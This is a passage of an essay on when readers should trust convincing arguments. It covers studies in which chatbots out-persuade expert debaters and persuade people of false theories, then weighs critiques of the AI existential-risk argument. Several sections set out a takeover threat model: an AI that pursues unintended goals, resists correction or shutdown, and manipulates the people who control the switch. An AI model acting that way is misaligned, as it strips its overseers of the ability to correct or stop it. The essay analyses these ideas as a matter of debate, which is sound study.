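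Straight after the conversation, the researchers corrected everyone they had misled. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving participants less convinced than when they started. Correcting people immediately was the only ethical way to run the study, but it means we can't tell how long a false belief would have lasted without a correction, or whether a correction a month later would have worked as well.

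### Against champion debaters

A gifted writer like Velikovsky is much more persuasive than the average believer, so it matters how chatbots compare with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, talked to an AI system or a human who tried to change their minds, and then rated the statement again.

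The strongest human opponents were 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study their own transcripts and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, these debaters made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but they moved opinion just one point more than before, a difference that could easily have been chance.

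The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI answered almost at once with 294 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. A reader who meets a dozen facts in a paragraph can't check them all. Hancock has the same advantage of volume over any archaeologist who has to answer him live. Knowing the subject helped participants resist the AI somewhat, since its lead was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less informed ones.

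In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real money for Save the Children, so its effect extended beyond rating-scale answers.

Reasonable people disagree about British policy, so Hackenburg and colleagues weren't measuring whether AI can make people believe something false. But their result makes the one by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues more worrying. If a system can argue for a false theory about as effectively as against it, and is also more persuasive than a champion debater, a reader's failure to find a good reply is even weaker evidence for the theory than it was when a human wrote the argument.

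### A whole book and a slow rebuttal

None of these studies gave educated readers a complete fringe book and followed them as they read its critics. The conversations lasted minutes, and participants already had some opinion about most of the theories. A reader of *Ages in Chaos* spends days with one author on an unfamiliar subject, and the author decides what the reader learns and in what order.

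The studies also stopped after one rebuttal. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, belief rose when a model argued for the theory and fell below its starting point when a second model corrected it. Participants were persuaded by whichever argument they saw last, as Alexander repeatedly was. A better test would randomly assign graduates to read *Ages in Chaos* or an ordinary history of Egypt, then show them William Stiebing's objection about the pottery, then the best reply that Velikovsky's supporters could write. It would measure belief after each step and again a year later. If those who ended up agreeing with the critics still did after a year, and those who ended up agreeing with Velikovsky had become less convinced, readers could trust their own judgement more than Alexander trusts his.

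## Whether the cases justify the rule

Nobody has tested how often *Ages in Chaos* convinces readers, so a reader who finds a fringe book convincing has to guess how often a false book would have convinced him. Alexander's argument for the refusal rule depends on that guess, because it holds that being convinced is no evidence when false theories convince as often as true ones.

Suppose a reader meets 10,000 unorthodox theories, of which 1% are true, and that true theories convince him 90% of the time.

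| | False theories convince him 60% of the time | False theories convince him 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True theories that convince him | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| False theories that convince him | 5,940 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a convincing theory is true | about 1.5% | about 15% |

A convincing argument gives the gullible reader in the first column almost no evidence that the theory is true. The discerning reader in the second column would be wrong to ignore it, because it makes the theory about fifteen times as likely as before. But the theory is still about 85% likely to be false, so even he shouldn't believe it because of one argument.

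The chatbot experiments give a rough idea of which reader is more typical. In those experiments, the odds that a very large change of mind was towards the sceptical side were only 16 to 7. If books persuade readers in the same proportion, a change of mind that large should raise a 1% prior to only about 2.3%. The true figure for books may be lower, because publishers and word of mouth filter out weak arguments, so the false theories that reach a reader are more convincing than false theories in general.

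### Five theories that cannot all be true

Alexander estimated his own gullibility by reading rival authors whose theories contradicted one another. A reader can do the same without knowing anything about the ancient Near East. If five books with incompatible theories of the Flood each seem convincing, at least four of the theories are false.

How gullible this makes him depends on what else he read. If he read only those five books, every false theory he met convinced him. If he read fifty rival theories and thought forty-five of them silly, then only 8% to 10% of the false ones convinced him, and finding a theory convincing should raise his probability that it is true from 1% to roughly 9%. People probably remember the books that gripped them better than the ones they gave up on, so a reader who judges from memory may think he is more gullible than he is.

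Alexander described a second escape of this kind in *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten. As a teenager he believed Graham Hancock's theory of a lost civilization. He learned to scuba dive, and at a site where Hancock had reported underwater pyramids he saw what looked like pyramids. The sceptics he consulted mostly called believers stupid or racist, and none explained the pyramids. He changed his mind after about five years, partly because he learned how natural processes can produce rock that looks artificial. He had also noticed that some books put Atlantis in the Atlantic, others in the Pacific and others in Antarctica, and that when he forced them into one story it had more anomalies than the historians' version. He gave up the theory by reading more about the subject, which he would not have done if he had followed the refusal rule.

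A person can also know that an argument is bad without finding the mistake. Schoolchildren sometimes see a "proof" that 1 equals 2, which hides a division by zero. A pupil who can't spot the trick is still right to reject the conclusion, because he has much better evidence that 1 is not 2 than that he can spot every bad step. A reader of Velikovsky is in a similar position only if he has good independent evidence against the theory, and for most readers that evidence is the opinion of specialists.

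### Deferring to the experts

The philosopher Michael Huemer gives a general argument for relying on specialists in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He questions the common textbook advice that students should weigh the arguments on a public controversy and make up their own minds. He compares three strategies. Credulity means finding out what most experts believe and believing it. Skepticism means giving up on finding the answer. Critical Thinking means judging the arguments oneself and giving no weight to the experts' authority.

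Huemer compares choosing between the experts' judgment and one's own to choosing between two measuring instruments, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who could use only one would pick the better, even if the worse one was his own eyes. When the experts agree, a person who judges for himself gains nothing if he reaches their conclusion, is probably wrong if he reaches a different one, and has probably missed a truth if he can't decide. When the experts disagree, intelligent people with years of study have failed to settle the question. An amateur is unlikely to do better, so Huemer advises him to suspend judgment.

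A reader could use both instruments. Suppose they err independently and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand. When the instruments agree, they are right about 86% of the time. When they disagree, the better one is right about 73% of the time. The worse instrument therefore affects how confident the reader should be, but never which answer to accept. Huemer thinks even this small gain isn't worth the risk, because people give their own impressions too much weight.

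Huemer also imagines a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied a disputed question in ethics and announced the answer. Few professors would believe the answer just because the student had reached it, and Huemer asks why the student should believe it for that reason.

Most philosophers who study knowledge recommend critical thinking, so an ordinary reader who defers to experts, as Huemer advises, should reject his advice. He replies that he is writing for those philosophers, who can't settle the question by consulting one another's opinions until some of them have looked at the argument. Vaidya (2013) objects that nobody can rationally accept a claim without at least minimal critical thinking. That seems right, since readers have to work out who the experts are before they can defer to them. But they can do that without judging the evidence for evolution themselves, which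 Huemer thinks they will do badly.

Huemer's policy differs from the refusal rule because it defers to specialists. A creationist who can't answer a biologist and doesn't change his mind is following the rule, whereas Huemer would tell him to accept evolution. Without that deference, the rule lets readers keep whatever they already believe. Alexander partly noticed this in his Slate Star Codex essay, where he remarked that in some circles, believing that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

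### Choosing between experts

In many of these disputes, both sides had people with credentials. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can reasonably prefer one expert to another. He suggests looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and reputation among people able to judge, their interests and biases, and their past record.

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but he can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as indirect evidence of who knows more, but warns that quick, smooth answers may come from debating skill. Velikovsky's exchange with Huber in San Francisco supports that warning.

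The number of experts on each side counts only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert gets questions of this kind right 80% of the time. His opinion moves even odds to 4 to 1. A second, equally reliable expert who independently reaches the same answer moves them to 16 to 1. If the second would have agreed whether or not the first was right, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many more like him agree. Goldman therefore wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general.

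On interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can judge today. Few people can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Experts who have passed such tests can vouch for others.

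Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that these checks help a reader who really doesn't know whom to trust. He accepts that they are sensible, but thinks people on every side of a dispute already use them, each respecting credentials from the institutions they already trust. Clever doubters can also imitate the signs of expertise by debating well, recruiting people with real qualifications and attributing the consensus to groupthink. To judge whether climate scientists rely on one another too much, a reader would need to know how much they should, and that takes expertise in the field. Levy concludes that people can use the checks to extend trust they already have, but not to find out whether that trust was justified.

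Levy compares the novice's task to what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne and others call epistemic trespassing, in which an expert passes judgment on a field outside his own. According to Levy, Ballantyne allows that a trespasser's skills sometimes carry over. But trespassers are usually less reliable than the field's own experts, and they may not know enough to notice. Frederick Seitz was a trespasser on climate and Kary Mullis on AIDS, and so was Wegener on the continents, though he was right. Levy reasons that if experts are unreliable outside their own subjects, non-experts who try to settle such disputes can hardly be better.

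Experts who trespass outside their field are sometimes easy to spot. In Astral Codex Ten's *Bounded Distrust*, Alexander noticed that the historians who had praised an article about Abraham Lincoln and Karl Marx were all socialists who studied other periods. By contrast, the statisticians and election-security specialists who thought a disputed American election was fair were talking about their own subject. But a job title doesn't always show whether someone is trespassing. Levy points out that physicists can be experts on climate, because climate science draws on several disciplines.

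Levy's pessimism fits long disputes between well-prepared opponents better than it fits most fringe books. Anyone with a good library could have found that Velikovsky had altered a quotation, and readers can notice that five theories contradict one another without trusting any institution. Levy thinks that if an easy check could settle a dispute, people would already have used it. That explains why the disputes that survive are hard, but someone new to Atlantis books hasn't yet tried the easy checks. Levy grants that reminders to look at credentials and funding are sometimes useful.

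### Alexander's second version

Alexander wrote about Hancock in 2023 because Chris Kavanagh, a critic of conspiracy theorists, had mocked Alexander for spending 25,000 words on ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms that many people took for COVID-19. About thirty studies had favoured it, several countries had adopted it, and the first few meta-analyses found that it worked. Alexander blamed these results on fraud, poor methods and journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and he thought some patients might also have had worms. Better trials later found that the drug did not work against COVID-19.

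In a calmer follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, he asked when ivermectin had turned from a plausible mistake into a conspiracy theory, and answered that there was no single moment, because doctors changed their minds gradually as better evidence came in. This makes the refusal rule hard to apply to a new medical claim, since by his account most doctors suspected for a while that the drug worked.

He then described three caricatured attitudes to conspiracy theories. People with the "Idiocy" attitude think that only fools believe such theories. Alexander thinks this leaves them defenceless, because when a theory convinces them, they reason that they aren't fools and so it can't be a conspiracy theory. On the "Intellect" view, these are ordinary theories with a very low probability, and people should discuss them like any others. On the "Infohazard" view, the theories are dangerous to know about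 because they can draw in clever people, who would do best to avoid them. Alexander has some sympathy with the Intellect view but thinks it is compatible with the Infohazard view.

He advises young people going online for the first time to trust experts over their own judgment, to a first approximation. If somebody is trying to confuse them about who the experts are, then to a second approximation they should trust prestigious people and large institutions, including professors, major newspapers and the government. He thinks experienced readers can sometimes drop the second approximation, but nobody should ever drop the first.

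He also advises readers who still find a theory overwhelming to note that its evidence looks decisive to them and that it resembles many theories that were false, without having to resolve the conflict. Alexander calls this walking around with a "knot" in one's beliefs, and he did it with Atlantis until he understood enough to settle the matter. In the meantime, he suggests asking whether the idea could be false even if everyone who rejects it is unkind and most of the usual rebuttals are bad. This question would have helped readers who caught Sagan misreporting Velikovsky, or who thought that the archaeologists' letter to Netflix avoided Hancock's claims.

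The knot improves on the original essay, in which Alexander refused to admit any possibility that the other side was right. A reader with a knot can give the theory a 1.5% or 15% chance of being true and carry on as before. For many theories this does no harm, since hardly anyone needs an opinion on who shot President Kennedy.

### When the heretic is right

The obvious objection to the rule is that it blocks every true fringe theory, so a reader who followed it in 1930 would have rejected continental drift. But it still produces far fewer errors in the example of the 10,000 theories. A reader who rejects all of them makes 100 mistakes. A discerning reader who believes every theory that convinces him makes 505, because he accepts 495 false theories and misses ten true ones, and the gullible reader makes 5,950.

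That comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. This is reasonable for continental drift but not for a warning, where missing a real danger may be much worse than taking a needless precaution. The discerning reader is convinced by 495 false alarms for every 90 real dangers, so he should act on a convincing warning if ignoring a real danger is more than 5.5 times as bad as responding to a false one. For the gullible reader, the threshold is 66 times. A reader can act on a warning he thinks is probably false, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

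The rule would do damage if specialists followed it too. Continental drift survived because geologists such as Holmes and du Toit took it up and improved it. Huemer wants experts to keep judging arguments on their merits.

Alexander also thinks that true heresies of the relevant kind are very rare. In a comment that appears to be his, under the post *On Investigating Conspiracy Theories*, the writer struggles to find any theory that proved true after nearly all the relevant experts had studied the evidence at length and denounced it as a conspiracy theory. Those conditions exclude some apparent counterexamples, since stomach specialists called Barry Marshall's theory preposterous years before the decisive trials, and the geologists who rejected continental drift were mostly American. But requiring that the experts studied the evidence at length also makes the claim harder to test, because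 a defender can always decide afterwards that they hadn't looked hard enough.

### When the experts are false or misreported

"Trust the experts" is also easy to exploit, as Alexander points out. His favourite example is a *New York Times* article which reported that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers, implying that most opposed them. In the survey behind it, supporters outnumbered opponents by 36% to 19%, and the rest were unsure or hadn't answered. Ivermectin's supporters also had an expert, Pierre Kory, a specialist in severe respiratory illness who had written a respected textbook.

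One defence is to choose the experts before hearing what they think. Science 2.0's *On Applied Epistemic Helplessness* describes how a columnist decided how to vote in 2013 on adding fluoride to the water in Portland, Oregon. Dan Kahan's work on politics and risk had made him worry that he would trust whichever sources he agreed with, so he listed his sources in advance and gave himself eight hours. He put the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, at the top, followed by five leading journals, in which he read only reviews and consensus reports. Below these he put science magazines, major newspapers and a few left-wing magazines with a record of exposing corporate wrongdoing. He found no sign of a controversy in any of them.

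Afterwards he watched a debate in which a toxicologist who opposed fluoride knew the literature better than the dentist who defended it. He thought he might have started out on the wrong side if he had seen the debate first. He also found some of the activists' papers convincing but gave them no weight.

A list like this prevents readers from choosing sources to suit conclusions they already like. It doesn't help someone who draws up a bad list, and the columnist admits that it has little value for people who think mainstream sources are fatally flawed, the group Levy is worried about.

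### When the reader's record does not carry over

Alexander learned from his own mistakes that he was gullible about ancient history, and he had a similar experience with medical theories. This shows little about how well he, or anyone else, judges arguments in other subjects. William Ashworth could see the errors in Velikovsky's astronomy but not in his mythology, so he would have rated his own judgment very differently depending on which part of the book he used to test it.

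A reader can measure his judgment separately in each field. In his first reply to Kavanagh, Alexander recommends practising on questions where the experts are nearly unanimous, by studying the evidence, reaching a conclusion and comparing it with theirs. Someone who does this twenty times in one field has a rough estimate of how often bad arguments there convince him, which is the number required for the calculation. The estimate will be too low if he knew the experts' answers in advance or if the settled questions were easier than the open ones.

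The reliability of specialists' judgment also varies by field. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts making judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices and have much the same biases. In a field where this is true, the specialists Huemer treats as a better instrument are no more reliable than the reader. That still doesn't justify readers in trusting their own judgment, because if neither is very reliable, the sensible choice is to suspend judgment.

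### The fields where the rule holds

These objections narrow the rule. If the great majority of the relevant specialists, in more than one country, have examined and rejected an argument for a theory, a non-expert shouldn't believe the theory just because he can't refute the argument. He can consider the theory slightly more likely, and he should still take precautions that are small compared with the danger.

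The rule holds best in fields where specialists have had time to test their claims in ways that could prove them wrong. Ancient chronology is one such field, because soil layers and radiocarbon dates can contradict a proposed date. Planetary astronomy and evolutionary biology also qualify, as does medicine once there are good trials. In a new area of medicine, such as the treatment of COVID-19 in 2020, there may be no settled view to defer to, and a reader who keeps his prior is relying on a guess he made before the evidence came in.

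The rule gives much less guidance about long-range forecasts. Agricultural experts in 1968 disagreed about famine and had no record of predicting such things decades ahead. A reader who couldn't refute Ehrlich had no good reason to be sure he was right, but also had no expert consensus against him. Suspending judgment then would have meant treating famine as a real possibility.

In philosophy there is often no test. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns whether we are living in a computer simulation, and has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. He approves of people's reluctance to do so. But readers who ignore the argument can't claim that specialists have refuted it, so they have less reason to be confident than readers who ignore Velikovsky.

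On moral questions, refusing an argument and deferring to experts can lead to opposite answers. A law student who had been researching the history of eugenics commented under Alexander's essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*, with only Justice Pierce Butler dissenting. He wrote no opinion, so nobody knows whether he had an answer to those arguments.

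## Arguments that AI risk belongs with these cases, and the replies

Scott Alexander won't change his mind about the Early Bronze Age no matter how good the argument is, but he takes arguments about AI risk seriously. In 2016 a critic of those arguments used Alexander's essay against them. Other writers have since compared AI risk with religious prophecies and failed scares, and people who worry about AI have replied.

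### The argument in five steps

The argument that AI could destroy humanity has many versions. The version here follows *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical review of objections to the argument.

1. People find it hard to state exactly what they want an AI system to do, so a capable system may pursue a goal its makers did not intend. King Midas got exactly what he asked for and then could not eat.
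2. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal and acquires resources, so a capable system is likely to seek these things.
3. AI systems that can improve AI systems may become far more capable than people, perhaps quickly.
4. When people notice that the goal is wrong and try to correct the system or shut it down, it will probably resist.
5. A system that is much better than people at planning, persuasion and everything else would win, and humanity could die out.

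AI could also cause a catastrophe more simply, by helping someone make a biological weapon. That danger doesn't depend on a machine having goals of its own, and most of the comparisons with fringe theories and prophecies don't address it.

People who accept the five steps disagree about how likely the conclusion is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think it is nearly certain, hence the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they call for a halt. Others claim only a substantial probability. The conclusion is about 95% likely if each step is 99% likely given the ones before it, but about 17% likely if each is 70% likely.

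Suppose a critic persuades a reader that the third step is only 30% likely. The first estimate falls from 95% to about 29%. The second falls from 17% to about 7%, which is still a high probability for the end of humanity. An objection can therefore refute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim of near-certainty and leave the weaker claim worth worrying about.

Some AI risk researchers look for weak steps in the argument themselves. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed the holes she saw. Her outline begins with a premise that the five steps assume, that superhuman systems will pursue goals at all. Reasons to expect this are that goal-directed systems would be valuable to sell and that training might produce them by accident.

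### An idea that eats smart people

The best-known version of the comparison is *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb that October and published on his site Idle Words. As a young man in Vermont, he often listened to a radio show about UFOs while driving home at night, and he would arrive convinced that one was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easy to persuade. AI scenarios gave him the same feeling, so he was delighted to find Alexander's essay on epistemic learned helplessness.

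Cegłowski distinguishes two ways to judge a strange claim. Suppose people in funny robes come to your door and say that a UFO will land in two years. On the inside view, you question them and weigh their answers, and after an hour they may have convinced you. On the outside view, you notice their robes, their remote compound and their habit of speaking in unison, and conclude that they are in a cult. He thinks the arguments for AI risk fail on both views.

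Matthew Gray replied for MIRI in 2017, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. On the inside view, Gray wins several of the exchanges. Cegłowski said that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not talk a cat into a carrier, so a machine without a body might not get people to do anything either. Gray answered that people are much easier to persuade or hire than cats, and that software with an internet connection could pay somebody to move the cat. Cegłowski also said that an AI, like a child, would need years of contact with the world to grow up. Gray replied that software can pool experience. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, and Gray estimated that Britain's National Health Service has that many in under four hours.

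One of Cegłowski's arguments supports the case for AI risk. "We can't even build a secure webcam," he said, so nobody will manage to program ethics into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. Gray agreed, and said that researchers should look for designs that don't have to be perfect, such as systems with limited tasks. If programmers can't build software reliably, the first step of the AI risk argument is more likely to be true.

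Cegłowski's best factual point was that the AI of his day worked by training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data. He saw nothing in such a system that it could repeatedly adjust to make itself smarter. Gray allowed that this might be true, but said it was a reason to think the danger was distant, and that people could usefully start working on a distant danger. Later events can help settle this dispute because it is about how AI develops.

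Arguing from the outside view, Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence a religion for atheists, who get to build their God instead of believing in one. It has an all-powerful being, an urgent call to act, requests for money and, by his count, four separate routes to immortality. He also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because nobody could test it by experiment "given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended his 2016 talk again in June 2026 and quoted that line without its last four words. The omission matters because researchers can now run experiments on AI systems that did not exist in 2016.

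Gray replied that medicine and religion are both said to heal the sick, and we tell them apart by their arguments and results. He also noted that outside-view arguments work equally well against true ideas. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. If Norman Borlaug had predicted that his wheat would save a billion lives, someone relying on the outside view would have dismissed him along with cranks who made similar claims.

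Gray is right that the robes can't distinguish Borlaug from a crank, but they are still a reason to start with a low prior, since cranks are far more common. Gray accepts this, but says that once he has heard someone's arguments, he can mostly ignore whether the person looked like a crank. That works only for a reader who can tell good arguments from bad ones in the field, and Cegłowski's point, which he took from Alexander, was that he himself couldn't.

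Unlike Velikovsky, Gray listed five beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to his critic. One is that a machine can become more powerful without becoming kinder. Another is that computing power can drive a loop of self-improvement, with a doubling time closer to weeks than to years. A reader who can't judge the whole argument can still watch for evidence about self-improvement.

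### The AI messiah

Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, made the religious comparison more precisely. He imagined a man who says that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years or perhaps in 20. The man says that we will all die or live in hell if we are unprepared, and that our descendants may fill the galaxy if we prepare well. Briggs thought most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form, and he gave them almost no weight because every past claim of that form had been wrong. He said surveys of experts from the same community would not sway him much either.

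The essay *The AI Apocalypse*, published by the Social Science Research Council, makes a similar comparison. It discusses a list of more than 200 predictions that the world would end, most of them linked to Judaism, Christianity or Islam. If these were 200 independent tests of one kind of claim, a common rule of thumb would put the chance that the next one comes true at 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

But many of the 200 were the same prophecy with a new date. The list also has a selection effect, because nobody would be left to add a successful prediction of human extinction. For the same reason, any species that calculates its own base rate of extinction will get zero. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* notes that the human base rate is zero, and concedes that this is only mild comfort.

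The result also depends on which past claims we compare AI risk with. One reader answered Briggs with the examples of a physicist who warns in 1942 that atomic weapons are coming, a doctor who warns in January 2020 about a new disease, and an Aztec scout who reports in 1519 that strangers have landed from giant boats. Some of the Aztec priests thought the strangers might be a returning god, but a ruler who dismissed the report because he thought priests were always wrong would still have lost his empire. Briggs replied that he meant only claims about a god-like being who brings either paradise or ruin. Those claims have a terrible record, while the record of the cases his critic would include is mixed, and nobody has a rule for deciding which set is the right comparison.

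Another reader, who was choosing a career in AI safety, accepted the low base rate. He wrote that most people who meet the AI risk argument have epistemic learned helplessness, and that this is often good for them. But a person who never trusts his own reasoning would divide his belief among the world's religions in proportion to their followers. He thought he could trust the argument because the people working on AI risk reason better than average, with more calibration, criticism and debate than most movements that expect the end of the world. That is a reasonable defence if it is true, but members of a movement are badly placed to judge it, and Velikovsky's supporters also thought they were the open-minded ones. It would help to know how well the group's dated predictions have done.

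An undergraduate essay, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, argued that climate scientists deserve more belief than people who warn about AI, because warnings about AI resemble Christian prophecy and warnings about the climate don't. A reader objected that scholars such as Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky had long compared parts of the environmental movement with religious sects. Anyone who had dismissed global warming because of that comparison would have been wrong.

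Another commenter under Briggs's essay suggested that people may be fitting a real technological danger into a familiar story about a saviour and a last judgement. If so, the likeness to religion is a reason to distrust the details, such as a single god-like machine that arrives on one day, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI is dangerous.

### Coffee and other false alarms

Sceptics often answer warnings about AI with a list of past scares that proved unfounded. In 2024 Alexander wrote an exasperated essay on Astral Codex Ten after somebody argued that people had once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. He replied that people had also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin.

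Alexander thought the coffee argument could mean that warnings are sometimes wrong, which everybody already knew, or that they are usually wrong, which would require a count that he doubted anyone had made or could make. A sceptic looking for a failed scare will find one whether one warning in ten is false or nine in ten are, so finding one is no evidence about the next warning. Alexander added that coffee was a bad example, because kings had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and to some extent they did.

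Alexander then caught himself making the same mistake with an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI. Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But it shows only that one expert was once wrong to call something impossible, and experts have also been right to call perpetual motion impossible.

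Paul Ehrlich's famine predictions are a much better comparison than coffee, because his mistake was in a factual claim and not in the arithmetic. The AI risk argument also combines some plausible general reasoning with factual claims that few readers can check, such as what goals a trained system will have.

A 2025 essay argued instead that past alarmists were often right, and that people who warned against old inventions would think our lives much poorer because we no longer recite poetry from memory or let children roam alone. Readers complained that the writer had picked convenient examples, as the sceptics do. One also noted that the examples concerned customs and morals, whereas the AI warnings are about survival. Someone can be right that books will weaken memory without having any skill at predicting catastrophes.

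The same readers argued about the Y2K bug, a fault that threatened older computers at the start of 2000. Little went wrong, even in some countries that had done little to prepare, which suggests that experts had exaggerated the danger. But those countries may have had fewer old computers, or may have used software that Western companies had already repaired. Engineers could easily test for Y2K by setting a machine's clock to the last second of 1999 and watching what happened, but nobody can safely test the arrival of a superhuman AI that way.

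### Who stays to hear the whole case

People who have studied the AI risk argument closely tend to believe it, and they often ask whether a sceptic has engaged with the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell explained why their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, in a post quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). People who find the first argument for an odd claim unconvincing usually stop there, so mostly those it convinced hear the second, and the same filtering happens with each later argument.

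Suppose a case consists of five arguments, each of which convinces 80% of the people who hear it, and that people leave at the first one they reject. Of 1,000 people, 410 hear the fifth argument and 328 accept it. Believers are then 80% of the people who heard the whole case, but only about a third of the original thousand. The sceptics left at different arguments, and whichever one a sceptic names, believers can truthfully reply that four out of five people who considered that argument accepted it.

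Trammell's model would give the same numbers if the claim were true, so it doesn't show that the case for AI risk is mistaken. It does mean that agreement among the people who know the arguments best is little evidence that the arguments are right. Archaeologists are filtered in the same way, since few people who think archaeology is nonsense take a degree in it, but a dig can prove archaeologists wrong.

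One commenter under the post said he had come to believe in AI risk partly by reading its critics over several years, because they didn't seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence, though not much. In Trammell's model, most critics would write weak criticism even of a false claim, because they left before they heard the later arguments. Another writer compared this to email scams, in which an obviously implausible story drives sceptical people away early, so the swindler deals only with the credulous. A movement with some ridiculous beliefs or an abrasive leader might have fewer good critics for the same reason, even if nobody planned it.

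The set of available arguments may also be biased. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has complained that people search much harder for arguments that AI will bring doom than for arguments that it won't. One critic illustrates the problem with a man called Dave, who listens to the Christians who knock on his door and then waits for atheists, but none come. He finds some on an internet forum, where most of them post rude jokes, and the Christians have prepared answers to the few real arguments he brings back. Dave would have much the same experience whether or not God exists, because atheists seldom go from door to door.

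Swoboda and colleagues noticed a similar imbalance. Academics have published long analyses of AI's existential risks, while the replies appear mostly in interviews, blog posts and social media. *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* raises the concern that because the arguments are mostly qualitative, a like-minded group can more easily overrate them.

Some people have tried to correct this imbalance. Grace published her list of holes, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, ran a contest for the best challenges to its own views. The winning essays were more sceptical about AI risk than the foundation was. But one reader was upset that the announcement made the foundation look as if it was growing less worried just when the reader thought the problem was most urgent. Sceptics in such a community may reasonably expect a cool reception.

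### Three popular objections

Swoboda and six colleagues set out to give the sceptics a fairer academic hearing. They rewrote three objections from the popular press as formal arguments and judged that none succeeds. The journal version of their review appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026. One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so a reader may want to check their reasoning.

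The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as misinformation and biased decisions. The review found little evidence of this, though it concedes that some distraction is possible. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Web searches about AI's present harms and funding for AI ethics groups had held steady or grown.

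The second argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, foolish or malicious, so we should work on those failings instead of imagining a machine takeover. The review replies that this is doubtful, because several careful researchers might each publish something harmless that becomes dangerous when combined with the others' work. If that also counts as a human failing, so does every accident with any technology, and the advice to work on human failings is too broad to act on.

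The third argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker said the answer to a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he thought AI could threaten humanity's existence, mainly through misuse. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people couldn't rely on stopping a superintelligence once it exists, because it could make money on financial markets and manipulate the people in charge of the switch.

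That answer depends on whether the idea of a superintelligence is sound. The authors, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define it as a mind that greatly exceeds people in almost every respect, including persuasion. Cegłowski used the cat to argue that intelligence might not bring that kind of power, and a definition can't settle whether it does. Nothing in the review counts against Pinker's advice, which Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend, though they doubt that people will follow it without a halt.

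### Who gains from fear, and who gains from doubt

Each side says the other is serving the AI companies. Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of present-day AI, sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in the same technology. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that such talk encourages investment, weakens calls for regulation and lets technology executives dominate the debate. On this view, a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising the product's power.

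People who worry about AI make the opposite accusation, that companies play down a real danger as the tobacco industry did. Swoboda and colleagues say that executives in such industries have usually played down risks and rarely exaggerated them.

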